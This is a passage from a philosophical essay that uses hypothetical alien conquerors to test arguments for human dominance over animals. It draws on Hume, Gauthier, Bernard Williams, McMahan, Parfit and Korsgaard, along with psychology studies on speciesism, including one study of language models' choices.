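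Hume said that this was plainly our situation with regard to animals. He thought Europeans were so superior to "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position toward them, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also said that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery. Men together were strong enough to keep this up everywhere, he thought, but women were commonly charming enough to break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights.

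These examples are awkward for his theory. He seems to think that Europeans were mistaken about the Indians, presumably because the Indians were not as helpless as his imaginary creatures. But then, if better European weapons had made the Indians that helpless, they would have lost their claim to justice. Most people think that robbing someone who can't fight back is worse, if anything. It is also hard to believe that women have a claim to property because men find them charming.

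If humans were the weaker creatures, Hume's visitors could take our houses without injustice, but they would still have to treat us gently. That duty would rule out farming us for meat, and it also seems to rule out our keeping a sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in. So Hume does not support the view that the strong may do whatever they like.

### Bargaining with the visitors

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier based his theory of morality on mutual advantage. He was a contractarian, and contractarians hold that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979), he took up Rawls's suggestion that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice.

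Two farmers with neighbouring fields can each choose whether to steal from the other. If neither steals, each gets a benefit of 3. If both steal, each gets 1, because they waste so much time guarding their crops. If only one steals, the thief gets 4 and the victim gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each farmer does better by stealing, whatever the other does, yet if both steal they get 1 each instead of 3.

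Gauthier's solution, according to Wikipedia's article on his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, is for the farmers to become "constrained maximizers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate with them. Two farmers who know this about each other will leave each other's crops alone and get 3 each, so they have a selfish reason to accept a moral constraint.

Suppose the visitors replace one of the farmers. They get 10 if they take everything, whether or not humans resist, and 6 if they share. They face no dilemma, because no agreement with humans could leave them better off than taking everything. Gauthier acknowledged that beings can expect cooperation to benefit all of them only if their abilities are roughly equal or complementary, and so moral constraints would not protect horses. For the same reason, those constraints would not protect humans from the visitors.

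Our ability to negotiate, which horses lack, would not by itself include us in the agreement that theories like Gauthier's describe. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that this agreement is purely hypothetical, so the inability to sign a contract does not by itself exclude horses or small children either.

*Glaucon's Problem* connects Gauthier's project with Plato's *Republic*, in which Thrasymachus says that justice is only the advantage of the stronger. Socrates wins the argument, but Glaucon is not convinced. He describes a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and asks why anyone who could get away with injustice would still be just. Gauthier has a good answer for people who don't have the ring, but the visitors are in effect people who do.

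Animal Ethics points out that a contract theory like Hobbes's could even endorse slavery, because Hobbes let people with more power bargain for better terms. *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung* finds that Gauthier's theory has counter-intuitive implications for slavery and for the protection of animals. The paper argues that a contractarian can't avoid all of these implications, and that whether we should accept them depends partly on whether practical reason is only a means of getting what we want.

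Andrew I. Cohen (2016) is more hopeful. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, he argues that contractarianism can require decent treatment for many animals, even if it gives some beings more moral standing than others. One way this could happen is if some of the strong are fond of the weak. Visitors who were fond of humans might refuse to cooperate with other visitors unless they left us alone, much as dog lovers demand laws against cruelty to dogs. However, this protection would depend on the visitors liking us, and on Earth it has worked better for popular animals, such as pandas, than for less popular ones, such as carp.

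Gauthier's theory explains well why people of similar strength should keep their agreements. But it also implies that we would have no moral complaint if the visitors enslaved us, which is a good reason to doubt that mutual advantage is all there is to morality.

### What natural selection favours

People who say that every species pursues its own survival usually take this to be a biological fact. Many biologists once assumed something similar. In 1962, for example, V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that their population does not exhaust its food.

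The American biologist George C. Williams attacked explanations based on the good of the group in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Suppose most birds in a flock hold back and raise three chicks, but a few raise five. If chicks inherit their parents' habits, birds that raise five will become more common, even if the flock eventually runs out of food. Williams also distinguished a herd of fast deer from a fast herd. Each deer is fast because predators ate the slower ones, not because speed was good for the herd.

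Sex ratios test whether natural selection favors the growth of the population. A species would usually grow fastest with few males, because one male can father young with many females, as a bull does in a dairy herd. But imagine a population of 10 males and 90 females in which each female has 4 young. The 360 young have only 10 fathers, so the average male has 36 offspring. Parents who produce sons will therefore have many more grandchildren than parents who produce daughters, and the tendency to produce sons will spread until the sexes are about equally common. Most species do have about as many males as females, even though their populations would grow faster with fewer males.

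Animals sometimes do things that are bad for their species. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, because the mothers will then mate again sooner. Roots of Progress' *The surrender of the gods part 2* notes that members of the same species compete for dominance and mates.

Later work made group selection respectable again, in a more limited form. Some parasitic wasps mate with their siblings before leaving the host they grew up in, and produce far more daughters than sons. In 1992, George Williams himself accepted this as a case of selection between groups, since groups with more females send out more offspring. In 1996, the geneticist William Muir reported breeding hens from the most productive cages rather than from the most productive individual birds. The hens had been pecking one another to death, and the yearly death rate in the cages soon dropped from 68 percent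 to about 9 percent.

Biologists still argue about whether to describe such results as group selection or as selection for helping relatives. Either way, a cage of hens is a much smaller group than a species, and nothing in this work suggests that natural selection generally produces whatever is good for the species.

A species can't pursue anything, because it has no desires or plans. Individual pigs look for food, and individual farmers try to earn a living. A farmer who raises 2,000 pigs isn't trying to prevent human extinction, and would presumably keep raising them if he knew humanity was safe.

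Even if natural selection had made every animal serve its species, that would explain the animals' behaviour without justifying it. Male lions kill cubs because of their evolutionary history, and some human violence may have a similar origin, but no judge would accept this as a justification for killing a child. A billion years of evolution would not justify the visitors' desire for conquest either.

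### Dominance as a fact

Desmond makes a more careful case for accepting human dominance. He criticises what he calls the egalitarian narrative, on which humans are just another species with a duty to fight their tendency to dominate. He thinks this wrongly treats dominance as optional. Even when humans set up a nature reserve, they decide which animals need protection and how to protect them, and animals such as orangutans have no say.

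A post on the blog Practical Ethics argues that humans can dominate the natural world even though they could not survive its collapse. It compares them to the lord of the manor, who was still the lord despite being unable to survive a revolt by all his peasants at once.

Desmond seems right that people can't escape this position by wishing to be equals. As long as they can drain a marsh, leaving it alone is also their decision. But he says that human success "cannot be a justification for unbridled exploitation" and compares our relation to other animals with an adult's relation to a child, which brings duties of care. Similarly, visitors who could take the Earth whenever they liked would have to decide what happened to us, but they could decide to leave us in peace.

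Desmond also says that people rarely dominate animals for the sake of it. They want to cure diseases, fight poverty and bring up their children, and animals suffer as a by-product. This is probably true, but much of that suffering has little to do with survival. According to Desmond, people in the United States, Australia and Argentina each eat more than 100 kilograms of meat per year, about as much as in 1970, although they could afford satisfactory substitutes. Scientists used an estimated 115 million animals for research in 2005 and 192 million in 2015. Some of that research saves lives, but Desmond distinguishes testing a new chemotherapy from testing a new moisturising cream.

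The need to survive might excuse a hungry hunter in the Arctic who kills animals for food, and perhaps some medical experiments on animals. It doesn't excuse someone who buys bacon in a shop that also sells plenty of beans and bread. Nor would it excuse aliens who took our planet when they already had several comfortable ones.

Killing may be unjustified even when it is necessary for survival. In 1884, two English sailors who had been adrift in a small boat for almost three weeks killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, and ate him. They would probably have starved otherwise. A court convicted them of murder, though they served only six months in prison. Visitors from a dying planet who killed us for our land might deserve similar leniency, but their need wouldn't show that they were entitled to kill us.

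### Being able to ask

The deflationary account is right that a farmer can spray locusts without believing she is superior to them. Bernard Williams made the same point about people who use insecticides.

But she does have a reason for spraying, because otherwise the locusts would eat the crop and her family would go hungry. Someone can need a justification without needing to be superior, since we can ask whether this reason is good enough, whether she could have used a net, and whether she would be justified in spraying harmless butterflies.

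A lion doesn't need a justification because it can't look for one. People who defend eating pigs by pointing out that lions eat zebras are offering an argument, which no lion does.

Suppose an alien visitor who is about to clear a city wonders whether she should. Knowing that her species has always expanded won't help her decide. She is capable of both clearing the city and sparing it, so neither would be contrary to her nature. She may decide badly, or find that she doesn't care what happens to us. But since she has asked the question, she can't say that it never arises for beings like her.

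### Conquest and resistance

If nobody needs a justification for pursuing their own survival, the visitors may conquer us and we may resist them, just as two chess players may both try to win and neither has to let the other succeed. A visitor who claimed no right to the Earth and expected us to fight for it would be consistent, and more honest than one who called human rebels criminals.

This account gives no guidance to someone who has to choose how to act. Suppose one of the visitors' engineers could disable their fleet, or a human official has to decide whether to give the visitors a list of people in hiding. On this account, both may do whatever they like. It would also permit the visitors to exterminate us as readily as to take a single empty desert. Chess players, by contrast, have agreed to play, and rules limit what they may do to each other.

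A justification has to count in favour of one side, so it is seriously flawed if it permits both conquest and resistance. Someone who refuses to justify anything can permit both without this problem. But people who defend pig farming by saying that the strong prevail usually want a justification. They think the farmer is doing nothing wrong, and that someone who broke into the farm at night to free the pigs would be doing wrong.

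People who defend a farmer's killing of animals for food could drop their other justifications and say only that the farmer is stronger. They would then have to say the same about stronger visitors who ate human children. They could fight and hate the visitors, but they could not say that the visitors were wronging the children. To say that, they would need a standard that applies to the strong, including the farmer.

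## Whether loyalty to one's own species is reason enough

The visitors could give a gentler answer than the Athenian envoys gave at Melos. They could say that they put visitors first because they are visitors, just as humans put humans first. A father who feeds his own children before a stranger's isn't claiming that his children are better or boasting of his strength. This deflationary account relies on an own-kind principle, under which an agent may give extra weight to members of its own kind.

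### "It's a human being"

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the human species in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from late in his life. He argued that we can put humans first simply because they are "more important to us". Critics of speciesism often suppose that anyone who does this must think humans matter more to the universe, but Williams didn't believe that anything matters to the universe.

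Critics may also object that "she's one of us" is no better as a reason than "he's white". If an employer hires someone because he is white, we can ask what that has to do with the job, and racists have usually felt obliged to invent an answer. Williams thought that people who put humans first don't feel obliged to give a further reason. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send as much help as we can, without first asking what they are like or justifying the rescue by saying that humans have languages and literatures.

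Williams doubted that citing distinctive human abilities would help justify the preference for humans. Humans have complex languages and technologies that build on earlier ones, but it is hard to see what this has to do with eating pigs and not people. "It's a human being" therefore seems to work as a reason without further support. He admitted that this doesn't prove the preference is free of prejudice. A critic could say that a prejudice must be very deep if people can't even think of an excuse for it.

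Williams also argued that critics of species loyalty have the same problem. Singer would replace species membership with properties such as self-awareness and rationality, and would check whether each individual has them. Williams asked why these properties should matter morally if being human does not, since we value human beings as well as rationality. This is a good reply to people who base moral status on reason. It is less effective against those who base it on pain, because pain matters to a pig regardless of what humans value.

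### Whether a racist could say the same

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) replies to a long critique of Williams by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argued that racists happen to give further reasons for their prejudice but don't have to, since we can imagine one who says only "because he's white." Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, not how they must work. Grau is probably right about what Williams meant. But if Savulescu's imagined racist would be just as wrong as one who gave further reasons, the lack of a further reason can't be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable.

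In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest why nobody has had to find a reason beyond loyalty to the species. As far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that being human matters, and they are the ones who benefit from it. Pigs can't ask humans to defend their privileges, as women could ask men. If alien visitors arrived and asked, humans might soon make excuses too.

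The paper also questions whether our response to the fire depends on species. Suppose everyone in the building is permanently unconscious. They are still human, but it is much less obvious that we should send all the help we can. The paper concludes that we mainly value the capacities that make someone a person, such as self-consciousness. But permanently unconscious humans have little or nothing to gain from a rescue, which may explain our reaction just as well. A better test would compare a human with an animal that had as much to gain.

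As further evidence, Savulescu noted that doctors sometimes disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage. Grau replies with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out in 1978 that we do not eat our dead. A corpse can't reason or feel, so our refusal to eat it seems to show that being human matters to us apart from any capacity. McMahan believes that how we should treat an individual depends on that individual's own properties. He concedes that people who share his view would find it hard to justify treating human and animal bodies so differently. But he asks whether this is evidence against the view or a reason to change how we treat the bodies.

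Diamond's example shows that people's concern for humans isn't just a concern for intelligence or feeling. But refusing to eat dead relatives harms nobody, whereas killing a pig deprives it of everything it has. A custom that permits serious harm needs more justification than one that only forbids eating something. The visitors might also have their own customs, such as burying their dead with great ceremony while eating ours.

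Savulescu's most frequent complaint was that species membership is arbitrary, because it consists only in being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes. He imagined finding out that half of the people around us are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concluded that species can't be what we care about. Grau answers that we care about whether someone is human in the everyday sense, which is older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours.

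This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the boundary less firm. If silicon people are human because they live among us as humans do, aliens who settled here might also become "one of us" after a few generations. Whether enhanced descendants remained human in this sense would depend on how they lived. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, but concludes only that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist.

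### Caring about all suffering equally

Williams also attacked the impartial standpoint from which critics condemn loyalty to humans. Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. He thought that taking on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could.

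Singer and Savulescu replied that the observer would also consider the world's happiness. Singer said that only an extreme pessimist would then expect it to choose annihilation. Grau doubts that the happiness would console the observer much. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Alyosha says he would not agree to create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death, and the ideal observer would have to take on the suffering of many such children.

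But we can be impartial without being this observer. Someone who decides where to send ambulances can treat a stranger's broken leg as seriously as a friend's without feeling every patient's pain, and she would do the job badly if she did feel it. Williams was right that nobody can care equally about all suffering, but, as he recognized, it doesn't follow that we may ignore the suffering we don't feel. He thought we have reasons to extend our sympathies to animals, and pointed out that we call people who do so "humane".

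### Williams's aliens

Humans rarely have to say what loyalty to their species involves, because no other animal on Earth can put its own kind first on principle. Williams imagined several kinds of aliens who would make this necessary.

The first aliens are openly hostile, as in the film *Independence Day*. Williams thought this case was fairly easy. He wrote that it would be "quite crazy" to argue about whether such aliens had a right to eat us. We should simply defend ourselves, as Stirner did against the tiger. The case would also be easy if the aliens had come to help us in ways we could recognise as help.

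The next aliens are kind but disgusting. Their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher might remind us that being disgusting is not a moral fault, but the aliens might also want, without any aggression, to make the world more disgusting by our standards. Williams suggested that humans and aliens might share moral principles and still be too different to live together. It might then be best to agree not to attack each other and to live at a distance.

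Williams imagined other aliens who are fairly good-looking, reasonable and extremely benevolent, and who have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence or assertiveness about one's species is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians probably among the collaborators. The resisters might use the slogan "Defend humanity". He compared them to Basque separatists, who appeal to loyalty to a group. He thought we already rely on a similar loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human.

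Finally, the aliens might conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams did not say that the aliens would be right, or that people who believe in universal moral principles would have to agree. But if those people were reluctant to agree, he didn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. He thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

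Grau reports that Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. But if there really were no other way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, he thought we should side with the judge. Savulescu said that we could resist out of self-interest, just as someone with a moral duty to die for his country might still have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether impartial morality could justify resistance, not whether people might have reasons to disregard it.

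We could also oppose the aliens because we think nobody may exterminate a population to improve its surroundings. This answer to Williams's question doesn't require taking humanity's side in particular. Most people would presumably also object if the aliens planned to remove a species that no human had ever met, and loyalty to humans couldn't explain that objection. Utilitarians like Singer can't give this answer because they reject side constraints, so Williams's question is harder for them.

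Loyalty is a more persuasive reason when the aliens only want to manage us, because what we would lose is our way of life. Welsh speakers don't have to prove that Welsh is better than English to campaign to save it. But Williams noticed that many critically minded people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones. He left open why. It is probably because people who want to keep speaking Welsh threaten nobody, whereas an empire that bans Welsh to promote its own language threatens Welsh speakers. Humans would be the subordinate group under the visitors but are the dominant one on a pig farm, so "Stand up for human beings" makes sense as a call to resist the visitors but is an odd defence of slaughtering pigs.

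### How much extra weight

Nozick suggested an own-kind principle in his 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* for the *New York Times Book Review*. In a passage quoted in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn, 2017), he wondered whether simply being human "will command special respect only from other humans". He thought this might be an instance of a general principle that members of any species may give their fellows more weight than a neutral view would.

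Milburn finds Nozick's arguments weak and says that Nozick recognised this. Nozick wrote in the review that animals have some inherent value, so people may not treat them however they please. His principle has the same implication, because giving one's fellows *more* weight than a neutral view would means adding to a weight that everybody already has. Visitors who accepted the principle could favour one another, but they would have to start from what humans are owed on the neutral view.

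Suppose humans may give human interests double weight. A human gain of 10 then counts as 20, which doesn't outweigh an animal's loss of 30. A human gain of 20 counts as 40, which does, though it wouldn't if everyone's interests counted equally. So loyalty can change the outcome, but it doesn't permit a species to dominate others regardless of how much they lose. Likewise, non-human visitors who gave their own interests double weight could not impose a loss of 30 on a human for a gain of 10.

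A larger multiplier on human interests, such as a thousand, would permit us to cause a pig great suffering for the sake of a small human pleasure. But visitors who applied the same multiplier to their own interests could do the same to us. Anyone who accepts a large multiplier for humans over pigs but only a small one for the visitors over humans needs to explain why human loyalty deserves more weight than the visitors' loyalty.

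The size of the multiplier might depend on how important the relationship is. In *Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence of his former doctoral supervisor, McMahan complains that Williams never asked how strong a bond sharing a species is. You have a much stronger reason to help your own child than to help a stranger, but as an individual, you don't have a much stronger reason to help a stranger from your own country than one from abroad. McMahan thinks sharing a species is at the weak end of this range, along with sharing a race.

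*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* gives a more generous answer based on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of loyalty to one's country. Hurka thinks partiality depends on a shared history and the good it has produced. A former SS soldier shares a history with his old comrades, but because that history is evil, it gives him no reason to favour them. Humans share a long history that has produced science, art and a great deal of welfare, as well as much evil.

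The paper therefore suggests that if you could save either a human or a kindly extraterrestrial from a fire, you might be permitted to choose the human, because loyalty would break the tie between two beings who are equally persons. It adds that we might also be permitted to save humanity rather than an alien civilisation of greater objective value, just as you may sometimes put your family before the greater good, "at least up to a point". The aliens could also appeal to loyalty to their own species. Their history might be much longer than ours and have produced much more good, so Hurka's account gives humans no special advantage.

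### Helping and harming

All these examples concern whom to help, but the dispute about dominance is mostly about harm. McMahan thinks Williams's defence fails when applied to harm. You have a stronger reason to save your child's life than to save a stranger's, but your reason not to kill a stranger is not much weaker than your reason not to kill your child. Similarly, suppose someone's mental abilities were no greater than an animal's. If you then learned that he belonged to another species, your reason not to torment him would be about as strong as before.

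If McMahan is right, the calculation that gave human interests double weight was too favourable to humans, because it let a human gain of 20 outweigh an animal's loss of 30 even when humans caused the loss. On his view, humans may perhaps give their own interests double weight when deciding whom to rescue from a flood, but not when deciding whether to build a slaughterhouse. The visitors could likewise rescue one of their own before a human, but their loyalty to one another would not entitle them to farm us.

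McMahan had become a vegetarian before he met Williams, and could find no good argument for eating meat. For years he assumed that Williams must have one, and when he read the lecture shortly after Williams's death, he found it "a profound disappointment". But Williams does not directly argue in the lecture that we may eat animals. He accepted that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies towards animals, though he thought they put it in the wrong terms. One can consistently accept Williams's view of species loyalty and oppose factory farming, as Grau does, who defends that view and is utterly convinced by the moral arguments against factory farming.

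### When both sides are loyal

The own-kind principle can also justify both sides of a conflict, even when both apply it correctly. Suppose the visitors want a valley where humans live. They would gain 20 from having it, and the humans would lose 30. If the visitors count their own gain double, they get 40 against 30, so they take the valley. If the humans count their own loss double, they get 60 against 20, so they resist.

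If each side gives its own interests double weight, loyalty justifies both the visitors' taking and the humans' resisting whenever the visitors' gain is between half and twice the humans' loss, which here means between 15 and 60. If each side gives its own interests ten times the weight, the range is 3 to 300. The more loyal each side is allowed to be, the more conflicts there are in which loyalty justifies both sides.

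This need not be a mistake in the principle. If a pharmacy has one dose of medicine left, the parents of two sick children may both hurry to buy it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. But neither parent may snatch the dose from the other's child. A judge settling the dispute would have to treat the children equally, however much each parent loved their own. Humans and visitors would similarly need rules that did not depend on either side's loyalty. One example is the non-aggression pact Williams suggested for the disgusting aliens, which would let each side keep its preferences without imposing them on the other.

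### Experiments on species and capacity

People who put humans first might be responding to intelligence rather than species. The two nearly always go together among ordinary humans and animals, so it is hard to tell which one people are responding to. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) separated them in six studies of Americans recruited online.

In the first study, 250 participants read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans, some with higher mental capacities and some with lower. The researchers told them that all could suffer equally. Participants then chose who should get a life-saving medicine if there was enough for only one. When a human and a chimpanzee had the same capacities, about 78 percent favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had higher capacities, 66 percent still favoured the human and only 14 percent favoured the chimpanzee.

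Another 253 participants considered a future in which technology had given some humans and chimpanzees human-level or superhuman minds. When the two were equally capable, 70 percent favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 53 percent favoured the human and 29 percent the chimpanzee. Capacity made a difference, but species mattered more to most people.

People might instead value individuals according to what is typical of their species, as Carl Cohen did when he argued that humans are the kind of being that can make moral choices. To test this, the researchers had 559 participants read about either monkeys or an invented alien species called Atlans. When typical Atlans were described as being as mentally advanced as humans, 55 percent of participants favoured humans over them. When typical Atlans were described as having only basic minds, 60 percent did, which was not a significant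 difference. But 85 percent favoured humans over monkeys. Cohen's argument therefore doesn't seem to explain why most people put humans first, whether or not it is a good argument.

Two of the studies tested whether people would extend the own-kind principle to other species. In one, 79 percent of 394 participants said that a human with food to share should give it to humans rather than to equally capable chimpanzees. When a chimpanzee had the food, 60 percent said it should go to the chimpanzees. In the other study, 56 percent of 214 participants said a human rescuer should save a human rather than an equally intelligent Atlan, and nearly all the rest said the rescuer should flip a coin. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 40 percent said it should save the Atlan, 46 percent chose the coin flip and 14 percent said it should save the human.

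Many people therefore think it acceptable for aliens to favour their own kind, even over humans, though they are somewhat more accepting when humans do the same. They see no reason for partiality when the rescuer belongs to neither group. When a human had to choose between an Atlan and a member of another alien species, 95 percent recommended flipping a coin.

The last study, with 249 people, compared helping with harming. To help a human, 57 percent were willing to harm a monkey, but only 35 percent were willing to harm an Atlan. Participants thought typical Atlans and monkeys had about the same mental capacities, and neither is human, so loyalty to humans can't explain the difference. People seem to be especially willing to harm beings they think of as animals. Someone who defends farming by appealing to species loyalty may be leaving out part of what makes farming acceptable to them.

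### Children and language models

Children put humans first less often than adults do. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told adults and children aged 6 to 10 about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less so. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. The researchers tested 64 adults and 58 children in the United States, and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain.

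The researchers scored each answer as -1 for saving the person, 1 for saving the monkey, and 0 for being unable to decide. When the person and the monkey were equally smart, American adults averaged -0.62 and American children -0.14. Spanish adults averaged -0.60 and Spanish children -0.18. When the monkey was smarter than any human, adults in both countries still leaned slightly towards the person, but the children leaned towards the monkey, with averages of 0.41 and 0.45.

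In Spain, the researchers also put five monkeys in one of the boats. Adults choosing between one smart person and five equally smart monkeys averaged 0.16, so they were fairly evenly divided. This is roughly what we would expect if many people give humans extra weight but not absolute priority. But in earlier work that the researchers describe, most adults chose to save one human even over 100 dogs. Choices in a story about magic snow may also not be a good guide to what people would do in a real emergency.

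Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave the medical dilemmas to seven language models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all seven. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal capacities, all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five favoured the chimpanzee and two were neutral. But in boat dilemmas that did not mention capacity, the models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs.

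The researchers tentatively suggest that the models gave weight to mental capacity rather than species, and assumed that ordinary humans have more of it. But the questions about medicine drew attention to capacity, which may have led the models to give it more weight. If the suggestion is right and also holds for capacities above the human level, these models would have saved a visitor before a human, and Williams would presumably have counted them as collaborators.

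### What the findings can show about justification

These findings don't settle whether people are right to put humans first, since the participants were judging their own case. But the findings can show that a person's stated reason isn't their only one. Someone who says she favours humans because they are more intelligent, but saves a human rather than a more intelligent chimpanzee, must care about something besides intelligence.

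In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) consider whether learning where common intuitions about animals come from might debunk those intuitions. If you learned that you distrusted a colleague only because he looked like a childhood bully, you would have good reason to stop relying on that feeling. Similarly, if people think animals matter less only because animals aren't human, and species is morally irrelevant, then their intuition is no evidence about how much animals matter. But experiments can't show that species is morally irrelevant. Williams thought it was relevant, at least for humans deciding how to treat one another.

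The results for children are just as hard to interpret. If children favour humans less than adults do, the preference may be a prejudice they acquire as they grow up. It may also be something they ought to learn, like keeping promises or looking after their younger brothers. To tell which, we would have to ask what loyalty to humans permits. Saving a human first from a sinking boat is much easier to defend than harming a monkey to help a human.

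## Whether an agent unlike us has any reason to answer

One of the visitors might understand every argument humans give her, find no mistake in any of them, and go on clearing cities because she doesn't care what happens to humans. We can still tell her that she must justify herself, but it is less clear whether our demand gives her any reason to do so or only expresses what humans want.

Unlike a lion, the visitor can weigh reasons, so she could owe someone a justification. She doesn't have to care about humans to owe them something. A borrower who despises his bank or stops caring about his debt still owes the money.

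Some powerful agents may, like the lion, be unable to justify what they do. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) points out that a short-sighted machine could be superintelligent in practice, meaning extremely efficient at changing its surroundings to satisfy its desires, without being a rational agent with conscious goals, plans and values. We could fight such a machine or try to switch it off, but there would be no point in asking it to justify itself.

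Unlike a flood, the visitor can at least ask herself whether she has a reason to stop. The answer depends on what reasons are, a question in metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

### Williams on internal reasons

In a 1979 paper, "Internal and External Reasons", Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams said the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he believes he has. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. But Williams also thought that someone has a reason to do something only if he could conclude, by sound deliberation from what he already cares about, that he should do it. Philosophers call this an internal reason. An external reason would apply to him whatever he cared about, and Williams doubted that there were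 any.

Williams took another example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, if clear thinking would never lead Owen from anything he cares about to enlisting, he has no reason to enlist, however strongly his family feel that he should.

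The visitor might have internal reasons to spare us without having noticed them. Williams allowed deliberation to include imagination as well as logic, so a visitor who loves her own children might discover a reason by vividly imagining a human mother's grief. Curiosity might also give her a reason. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Jean-Paul Van Belle suggests that a superintelligent AI might protect older species because it could not fully reproduce some of their experiences. But a curious visitor might be satisfied with keeping only a few thousand humans.

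If the visitor cares about nothing that could lead her to spare us, Williams would say that she has no reason to. In a later essay, he discussed a man who treats his wife badly and, when told that he has a reason to be nicer to her, answers that he doesn't care. Williams thought we could truthfully call this man selfish, ungrateful or brutal, but he didn't think we could add that the man has a reason to change. Similarly, we could truthfully call the visitor brutal even if nothing we said gave her a reason to stop.

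This view also lies behind Williams's defence of loyalty to our own species. Julian Savulescu objected that critics of that loyalty can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in a cosmic order. Grau replies that this appeal seems to rely on external reasons, and thinks Williams probably had such reasons in mind when he accused moral philosophers of clinging to remnants of an enchanted world. If Williams was right about reasons, an agent has a reason to relieve suffering only if it already cares about something that would lead it to do so.

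### Parfit on agony

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Williams's theory left out the most important reasons. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that facts about what we do give us reasons, whatever we want. In one of his examples, someone knows that he will be in agony next year unless he takes a simple precaution now. He has thought carefully and made no factual mistake, but he doesn't want to avoid the agony or want anything else the precaution would achieve. If all reasons depend on what people care about, he has no reason to take the precaution, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

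In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt as much on a Tuesday as on any other day, and that he will mind the pain when it comes. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, although the man has made no mistake about the facts.

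We might say the same of a visitor who cares about pain in her own kind, understands that human pain is just as bad, and still gives it no weight. On Parfit's view, even she has a reason not to clear a city, because clearing it would cause agony.

But Parfit's most convincing examples are about a person's own pain. Someone who ignores the pain of others is much less obviously irrational. Parfit thought that when one act would be better impartially and another would be better for ourselves or those close to us, we often have enough reason to do either. So the visitors might have enough reason to rescue one of their own before two humans, but it is harder to believe that they could have enough reason to torture millions of people for a slightly better view of the sea.

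Even if Parfit is right that the visitor has a reason to stop, she may never notice it, or may notice it and ignore it. A smoker can know that he has a strong reason to stop smoking and still light another cigarette.

### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Christine Korsgaard tries to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing others. Her argument that things can be important only to some creature concerns value, but in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she makes a separate argument about reasons. Applied to the visitor, it goes roughly like this:

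1. The visitor can step back from her desires, so she needs a reason to act on one of them.
2. She finds her reasons in the ways she thinks of herself, such as being an engineer or a mother.
3. She needs to think of herself in such ways only because she is a reflective being, who can't act without reasons. So if she values anything, she must value herself as a reflective being.
4. Reasons are public, so whatever makes her valuable as a reflective being makes other reflective beings valuable too.
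5. So she must value humans.

If the argument works, it is enough that the visitor cares about something, such as finishing her spaceport, even if she doesn't start out caring about us.

Most of the problems are in the fourth step. Korsgaard supports it with an example in which you ask a stranger who is tormenting you how he would like it if someone did that to him. He can carry on, but he can't hear your words as mere noise. If he admits that he would object, and that his objection would give you a reason to stop, he has to admit that your objection gives him a reason too. Korsgaard thinks that an animal's cries also give us a reason to help it, so her argument would apply to a pig farmer.

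However, understanding someone's reason is different from sharing it. Two people bidding for the same house may each understand why the other wants it without having any reason to let the other win. Likewise, the visitor might accept that humans have excellent reasons to resist her but deny that this gives her any reason to leave.

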